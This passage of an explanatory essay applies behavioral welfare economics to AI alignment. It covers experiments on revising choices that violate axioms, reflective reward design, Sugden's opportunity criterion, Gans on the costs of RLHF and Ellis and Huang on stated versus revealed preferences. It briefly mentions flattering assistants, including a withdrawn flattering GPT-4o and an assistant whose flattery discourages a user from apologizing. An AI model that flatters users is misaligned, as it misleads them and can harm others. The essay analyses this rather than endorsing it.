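In a simpler online version with 500 people and a single axiom, however, people changed their choices to fit the axiom no more often than to fit its opposite (31% of conflicts in each case). Those who endorsed the opposite rule tended to understand the instructions less well, but some revisions probably still reflect a willingness to follow whatever rule people are shown.

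### Mistakes or intentional violations

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design because critics thought it favored the axioms. They called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a decision rule and left out the opposite rules. All 237 participants could revise all the relevant choices, whether or not they had endorsed or violated the axiom.

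People can have reasons to violate an axiom. For example, someone may pick the gamble with worse odds to avoid the regret of winning nothing when the other gamble would have paid €30. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it, and as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it. About 70% of the 240 cases that fit either description were intentional.

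Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which people each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the axiom. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their data, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. For transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, it fell from 73% to 43%.

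The 70% figure may also be too high. It includes people who rejected an axiom at the start, violated it, and then changed nothing, perhaps because they were tired. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the person's view of the axiom was the same at the start and end. So neither experiment gives a general rate of mistakes that a developer could apply to raters.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) examined whether people revise their choices just because they are invited to. They asked 596 students about hypothetical retirement investments, then invited them to reconsider consistent choices as well as inconsistent ones. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, people revised inconsistent choices 46.0% of the time and consistent ones only 1.9% of the time. Inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible by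 the end of the second session.

The students were therefore responding to the conflict, but they may still have felt pressure to remove it. Someone who thought the researchers disliked inconsistency would also have changed only the inconsistent choices. Reconsideration didn't reduce violations of one axiom, which concerns comparisons with what might have happened. This is better evidence against such pressure, because a general urge to look consistent should have reduced those violations too.

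### Stating a standard in a dialogue

These axioms only require choices to be consistent with one another. Dialogue can also help people work out what they want. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model helps each user develop a personal standard, then applies that standard as a reward.

In the first study, 21 participants judged whether a computer-controlled character behaved respectfully while picking apples near other characters' orchards. The procedure had four steps:

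1. The participant commented on a few varied examples.
2. The language model guessed which features mattered to the participant and suggested others to consider. The participant explained why they did or didn't matter, and could go through the examples again if their definition had changed.
3. The participant commented on the example for which the model's prediction was least certain.
4. The model used the whole dialogue to judge new examples.

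Participants then labelled 50 examples themselves. The system's judgements matched theirs 68% of the time, with respectful and disrespectful behavior weighted equally. The match was 59% for a version that used participants' comments on the examples but not the reflective exchange. In a second study, nine participants judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to harm one group or another. The match was 65% with the reflective exchange and 53% without it, although the evidence for a difference was weaker (p = 0.05).

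Ordinary labelling did better than the dialogue in one of the two studies. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's own labels reached 59% in the first study and 79% in the second. At the participants' average speed, 30 labels take seven or eight minutes, compared with 16 to 18 minutes for the dialogue. The longer dialogue gave better results for respectful behavior, where people's definitions differed widely, but not for the driving dilemmas.

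Some of the reflective version's advantage may also come from the dialogue's influence on participants, rather than from a better description of what they already wanted. Participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Only the reflective version had a record of that dialogue. Blair and colleagues could test for this influence by having participants label some examples before the dialogue, and by giving different participants different suggestions.

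### Why it matters who makes the correction

If an analyst adjusts a rater's vote to remove the effect of response length, one objection is that the rater has no inner rational agent who holds the corrected preference. Asking the rater to reconsider avoids this objection because the rater decides whether the first choice was wrong. If the rater understands the options, Bernheim's premise that people are the best judges of their own well-being supports accepting that decision.

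That premise applies only to a person's own life, so it doesn't cover paid raters who reconsider answers meant for strangers. Likewise, participants in the study of driving dilemmas gave moral views about whom a car should harm, which aren't evidence of their own welfare. Revised judgments have the most authority when users set a standard for their own assistant.

A revised choice is still a choice made under particular conditions. Nielsen and Rehbeck trust the later choice because people then have more information. But that information is about the axiom and their earlier choices, not about the gambles or their odds, which are unchanged. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, this is a choice reversal, because the person picks one gamble before seeing that their choices conflict with the axiom and another while that conflict is on the screen.

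If both choices stay in the welfare-relevant domain, P* does not rank the two gambles. If the person says "I misread the odds", the analyst has a good reason to drop the first choice, because it rested on a characterization failure. If the person says "It looked bad to contradict myself", the analyst has a reason to distrust the second choice. Benjamin and colleagues assume that more deliberation brings choices closer to what a person would want under ideal conditions, but they accept that this may not always be true. Anthropic's appeal to reflective endorsement depends on a similar assumption.

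### A fair way to ask again

A user might tell her assistant to be brief but keep voting for longer answers. A developer could show her the instruction next to two of those votes and ask whether she wants to change the instruction, change either vote, or keep them all. The message shouldn't call the votes inconsistent or mistaken.

Keeping a conflict should take a rater as much effort as removing it. In the laboratory experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, participants could keep a conflict by doing nothing. The share who did so rose from 31% at the first opportunity to 40% at the last, though the increase could be due to chance. In a version where people had more conflicts to consider, the share rose from 33% to 65%. A developer should therefore ask about only a few conflicts at a time and require an active answer, as the online version of the experiment did.

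The developer should also vary the order and the wording. Some users could see their instruction first, and others their votes first. If a dialogue suggests things to consider, it could stress saving time to half of the users and catching every detail to the other half. If users' standards follow the suggestions, the dialogue is shaping those standards rather than just helping users express them. Asking about votes that already fit the instruction would show how often people change their answers even when there is no conflict to resolve.

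A few weeks later, the developer should test the revised standard without reminding users of what they decided. The test should use new examples, because people may remember and repeat their earlier answers. A comparison group that never saw its own conflicts would show how stable ordinary choices are. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that some change is normal. If users' new choices fit their revised standard no better than the comparison group's choices fit its original one, the developer has little reason to prefer the revision.

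If the user's revised standard passes these tests, the developer can reasonably use it instead of her earlier votes when training or configuring her own assistant. If she keeps both the instruction and the votes, the developer can ask whether they apply to different situations. If they do, neither needs correcting.

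## Leaving the choice with users, or using a standard other than preference

The corrections so far are meant to make comparisons better evidence of what is good for users. A developer could instead let users choose between different kinds of answers, without claiming to know which is best for them. Or it could train a model to meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good tutor, even where people prefer something else.

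### Opportunity without consistent preferences

*The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) proposes judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people instead of by how well they satisfy preferences. Under this criterion, a person gains whenever they get new options and keep the old ones, whether or not their choices are consistent. Someone who wants cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday can have both if the cafeteria sells both, and nobody has to work out which one they truly prefer.

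Sugden argues in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that people have reason to value options they don't want now, because they can regard their future preferences as their own even without knowing what they will be. A 30-year-old choosing a pension, for example, can see that a larger one is better without knowing whether they will later want a world cruise, dementia care or a bequest to stray dogs.

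This example, from Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a defence of his 2018 book, also shows that he is addressing citizens. Welfare economists usually write as if advising a planner who wants to do what is best for everyone. Sugden writes more like a financial adviser, telling citizens which arrangements would serve their interests without judging what should matter in their lives.

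On this approach, anyone who wants to correct people's mistakes must first persuade them that they make those mistakes. Most people would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, so they might approve of a regulator that makes the important clauses prominent. Car buyers may not think that they ignore fuel costs. Unless they believe they do, Sugden argues, nobody can justify fuel economy rules to them as a correction of their own errors. A developer who wants to discount users' approval of flattery could likewise start by asking them whether they think flattery sways them.

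The criterion works less well for people who want fewer options. Sugden accepts that some people want limits they can't escape, for example on addictive products, but thinks such cases are exceptional. In a competitive market, firms tend to sell both the constraint and a way to escape it. A student who wants an assistant that refuses to write essays may therefore find it useless if they can turn the refusal off with one click the night before a deadline.

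### Whether welfare economics can avoid paternalism

Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and describes limitations of the opportunity approach. His main defence is that his method corrects errors of fact or logic but not what people want for its own sake, so it doesn't need to assume an inner rational agent.

Sugden accepts the part of Bernheim's method that leaves options unranked when valid choices conflict. This requires no inner agent, and he now thinks his book was unfair to call it "rather unhelpful". He still objects to how Bernheim decides which choices are mistakes. In their compound interest experiment, Ambuehl and colleagues trusted people's valuation of a stated payout over their valuation of the same investment described by its rate of return. Sugden replies that these are two ways of describing the same cash flow, like two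 languages, and neither is more correct. Someone without financial training may respond to "6% a day" without forming any belief about the payout, in which case there is no false belief to correct.

This is a serious objection to reconstructing what people believed, and it applies to raters too. A rater who picks a program that exposes passwords may never have thought about security. But investors spend the payout, not the rate, and the program exposes passwords whether or not the rater thought about security. Showing people the payout or the flaw before they choose can therefore help them, even if they had no false belief.

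Bernheim's best point against the alternative is that an economy either meets Sugden's criterion for whole markets or doesn't, so the criterion can't rank two economies that both fail it. Sugden concedes this and sketches an extension that measures how much groups of people can achieve by trading with each other. This kind of opportunity increases when two separate economies begin to trade, even though price changes may leave some individuals with fewer options.

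*On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2021) defends Bernheim's method on different grounds. Thoma starts with a problem with appealing to hidden, consistent preferences. If people already have these preferences, then every inconsistent choice goes against their own better judgement, which is implausible. If they would have them only under ideal conditions, the preferences may have little to do with what they want now. For example, people who knew everything would have no desire to read and learn, but this doesn't show that learning is useless to them now.

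Thoma proposes basing welfare on people's desires about features of the options, such as wanting a snack to be tasty, healthy and cheap. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pie because she wrongly thinks it contains meat has made a mistake by the standard of her own desires. But if she sometimes picks chocolate and sometimes a banana, she may be weighing taste and health in different but acceptable ways. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation leaves such pairs unranked, which is the right result if her desires don't settle the matter. Thoma adds that Sugden's criterion also leaves many cases unranked, because it can compare two sets of options only if one contains the other.

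Sugden replies that desires may depend on context as much as choices do, as he and his co-authors also argued about Joe's regret over the cake. Thoma also raises a difficulty for her own view. If we defer to people about their goals even when they are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't clear why we shouldn't also defer to them about how to reach those goals.

This difficulty hardly affects paid raters, who aren't choosing for themselves. It matters more when a developer overrules users about their own assistants.

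### What users could choose

Applied to AI, the opportunity criterion favors offering several models or styles and letting users switch between them. Adding a blunt style to a flattering one counts as an improvement, whichever one people use. The criterion doesn't rank the two styles against each other, so it can't be used to judge whether users gained when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o and restored the earlier one, although it would have favored offering both.

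Sugden (2023), in *Does behavioural public policy correct individuals' 'biases' and 'errors'?*, also wants regulators to ensure that sellers don't deceive customers or hinder them from looking elsewhere, so that result may be a weaker reason to reject the criterion than it looks. By this standard, a company could offer a style that praises good and bad work equally if it called the style "encouragement", but not if it called it "honest feedback".

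Labelling an assistant's settings honestly doesn't protect people other than the user. An assistant set to flatter its user may discourage them from apologizing to a friend, who had no say in the settings. Sugden concedes that his book doesn't consider how one person's opportunities might directly affect other people's sense of control over their lives. A developer would need separate rules for answers that harm others.

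### Applying preferences after training

Offering real choices also requires a model that can serve different preferences. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) works out when a developer should build preferences into training and when to apply them afterwards.

Suppose a filter estimates the probability that an answer is acceptable. Showing a bad answer costs 4, and withholding a good one costs 1. The filter should show an answer if its estimate is at least:

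cost of showing a bad answer / (cost of showing a bad answer + cost of withholding a good one) = 4/5

A novelist for whom both errors cost the same could lower the threshold to 1/2 without retraining the filter.

The developer could instead train the filter to treat one error as four times as serious as the other. If learning were free, the results would be the same. But training is limited by data, computing power and penalties on complexity, so changing the goal can change how much the filter learns. In this invented example, half of all answers are acceptable, and the filter divides them into two equal groups:

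| When preferences enter | Estimated chance that answers in each group are acceptable | Answers shown | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 10% and 90% | The 90% group | 0.25 |
| During training | 30% and 70% | None | 0.50 |

In the second row, neither group reaches the threshold of 80%. Lowering the threshold can't restore the distinctions that the filter failed to learn.

Gans proves that applying preferences afterwards is at least as good for every user, whatever their costs, under these conditions:

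- Training balances the benefit of more informative predictions against the cost of learning them.
- Building preferences into training reduces that benefit, and reduces it more for more informative predictions.
- One of the two resulting sets of predictions is more informative than the other in a precise sense, so that they can be ranked.
- Users can apply the best decision rule to the predictions at no cost.

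The proof covers predictions of a yes-or-no outcome. In symbols, its conclusion is:

E[V(Q₀)] ≥ E[V(Q₁)]

Q₀ is the prediction after training without preferences, Q₁ is the prediction after training with them, and V is the best average payoff a user can get from a given prediction. More informative predictions can't lower V on average, because a user can always ignore the extra information.

The condition about reduced benefits can fail. For a common way of weighting errors, it holds for all predictions only if neither weight is above 1. Weights of 1 and 0.25 satisfy it, but weights of 4 and 1 do not, even though the ratio is the same. Larger weights make accuracy matter more relative to the effort of learning, so building preferences into training could make predictions more informative. A developer therefore has to check the training setup before relying on the theorem.

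The assumption that users can apply the best rule is also doubtful. In a study of radiologists that Gans discusses, doctors often overrode confident and well-calibrated AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements. If using information takes effort, and people would use either version of the tool, building preferences in is better when:

effort per bit of information × bits saved > value lost

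If training with preferences saves the user half a bit of processing but loses 0.1 in value, it is better when the effort of processing one bit outweighs 0.2 in value. Gans points out that developers can often avoid this trade-off by training without preferences and then simplifying the display, for example by sorting predictions into a few levels of risk.

### The cost of fixing one objective

Gans treats RLHF as building preferences into the model that writes the answers. If the reward is correct and everyone wants the same thing, RLHF improves the average answer. If people want different things, it can impose what Gans calls a "capability tax":

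loss = best available score for this user − average score of the trained model's answers for this user

Suppose a model can write a short answer, which scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.4 for thoroughness, or a long one, which scores 0.3 and 0.9. The developer gives brevity 30% of the weight and thoroughness 70%, so the long answer wins by 0.72 to 0.55. For a user with the opposite weights, the short answer would win by 0.75 to 0.48.

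If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty weight τ is 0.05, ideal training makes the model write the long answer 97% of the time. The user's average score is then 0.49, 0.26 below the best available. With τ = 1, the model writes the long answer only 54% of the time, and the gap falls to 0.15. Gans therefore recommends less aggressive training when objectives may change.

The theorem compares RLHF with an ideal system that knows each user's weights and picks the best answer. In practice, generating many answers and choosing between them takes time and computing power, so RLHF may still do better when a system can generate only a few. The theorem also considers only one fixed prompt. If a user adds "be brief" and the model has learned to follow such instructions, much of the loss may disappear, depending on how well people can tell a model what they want.

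### Stating preferences or showing them

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with choices between lotteries. The 267 US adults in their analysis each made 13 choices, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Participants could look back at their choices while writing. They then made 13 new choices, and the researchers measured how many of these an agent predicted correctly. The agents' choices could determine a participant's bonus, which gave participants a reason to write useful instructions.

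| Information given to the agent | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| An AI-written description based on the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

All the agents in the table used Claude Opus 4.5. Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they weren't from the easiest questions.

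The choices did better mainly because people left useful information out of their instructions. When Claude described the same choices in words, its description predicted about as well as the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own instructions. People whose choices departed more often from standard economic theory were harder to predict from either source, but especially from their instructions. Their preferences may have been more complicated to describe.

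The advantage was less than half a question out of 13. Choices worked better for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. People also had trouble telling which worked better for them. Among those for whom one agent was better, 56% picked it when asked to pick between the two, which could be due to chance. A settings page that offers both methods would therefore leave many users with the less accurate one.

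The experiment measured whether agents predicted people's later choices, but those choices may be mistakes. Suppose a man writes "always take the higher average payoff" and later takes a lower one. An agent that matches his later choice scores better, but he might have preferred it to follow his instruction. When instructions and choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude agents given both followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 agents 49%, so whether an agent follows instructions or choices depends partly on the model.

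A developer could combine the two methods by asking users to compare a few pairs of answers, having the model describe what they seem to want, and letting them edit the description. Users could then reject a pattern in their own choices.

### Someone still designs the menu

A developer that leaves the choice with users still influences it by deciding which styles to offer, what to call them and which one new users get. As with the pension plan, many people may stay with the default.

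Sugden discusses a similar problem with insurance for new cars. Many buyers accept an expensive policy when they buy the car, but would turn down a cheaper one later if the first offer hadn't been available. They may pay too much attention to insurance at the dealership or too little afterwards, and psychology can't show which amount is correct. Sugden argues that a regulator doesn't need to decide, and can instead counter the dealer's temporary monopoly by making it easier for buyers to consider other offers.

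An AI company could likewise give each style equal prominence and make switching easy, without deciding which style users really prefer. It would still have to choose which styles to offer. If it picks a default because it thinks that style is better for people, it should say so. Sugden asks economists to be equally honest when a policy makes people better off "as judged by us" rather than by themselves.

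Having more options may also not make people feel more in control. *Taking psychology seriously* uses self-determination theory to critique the opportunity criterion, which it calls a step in the right direction but psychologically incomplete. Sugden agrees that feeling competent and in control matters to most people, but replies that they can take this into account when choosing among their options. Someone who dislikes adjusting settings can pick a simple assistant, if a company offers one.

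### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose that developers stop treating preference as the target. They reject four assumptions that they find in much of the field:

- People act roughly as if maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and AI systems should do the same.
- An AI system with one user should satisfy that user's preferences.
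- An AI system with many users should satisfy their combined preferences.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that preferences change over time and between contexts, and that people construct them from reasons and values that a ranking doesn't record. It considers learning a reward from people's choices suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale. It proposes that a general assistant should instead follow the norms of a good assistant, and that more specialized systems should follow the norms of their own roles.

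The student discussed earlier prefers a finished essay to a set of hints. A tutor should still give hints, because its role is to help the student learn, but a drafting assistant can write the essay. Each system follows the norm for its role, so neither has to work out what the student would want on reflection. However, a norm that suits most students can be wrong for one who only needs to hand something in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend having many systems with different norms, which would let that student choose another system.

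*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) proposes recording people's values in more detail. Choices reflect impulses, social pressure and addiction as well as values, and a preference ranking doesn't separate them. Written principles can express values directly, but plain text has no structure to show what counts as a value or how values support each other. The paper's "thick models of value" would supply that structure. For example, such a model could record that a user cares about health for the sake of vitality and joy, so an assistant wouldn't plan the user's whole life around living as long as possible.

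Edelman and colleagues also argue that behavioral economists already rely on outside norms when they decide which conditions are ancillary. This objection is stronger against purifying preferences than against correcting for screen position. Bernheim and Rangel's test identifies position as ancillary without a theory of what makes a life go well, but deciding whether an hour of scrolling reflects friendship or compulsion requires such a theory, or at least a good account of friendship. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

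### Choosing the norms and using comparisons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its norms, and they recommend looking for norms that people with different values can agree to. For example, students, parents and teachers may want different things from a school's AI tutor but still agree that it shouldn't write graded essays and should explain a step when a student is stuck. With a vote alone on which rules people like best, the developer would be relying on preferences again, and the result could depend on the wording of the ballot.

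Agreement still involves preferences, because what parents will accept depends partly on what they want. But it requires the groups to give reasons that others can question, which clicking on the better answer does not. Some of these reasons can be tested. If teachers say that hints help students learn, a school can randomly assign students to tutors that give either hints or full solutions and compare their results on a later exam taken without AI. If the groups still can't agree, the developer can offer tutors with different norms, as long as it is clear what each one will do.

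Comparisons would still help to train the tutor. Raters could judge which of two hints gives away less of the solution, which is a narrower question than which hint they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current methods partly for confusing these two kinds of judgement. Raters could still miss a mistake in the mathematics or favor the first hint they see, so the corrections for missing facts, attention and order would be useful here too. Students' own comparisons could decide matters that the norms leave open, such as whether the tutor is formal or playful. If students keep rejecting hints that follow the norms, the people who agreed on those norms would have a reason to review them.
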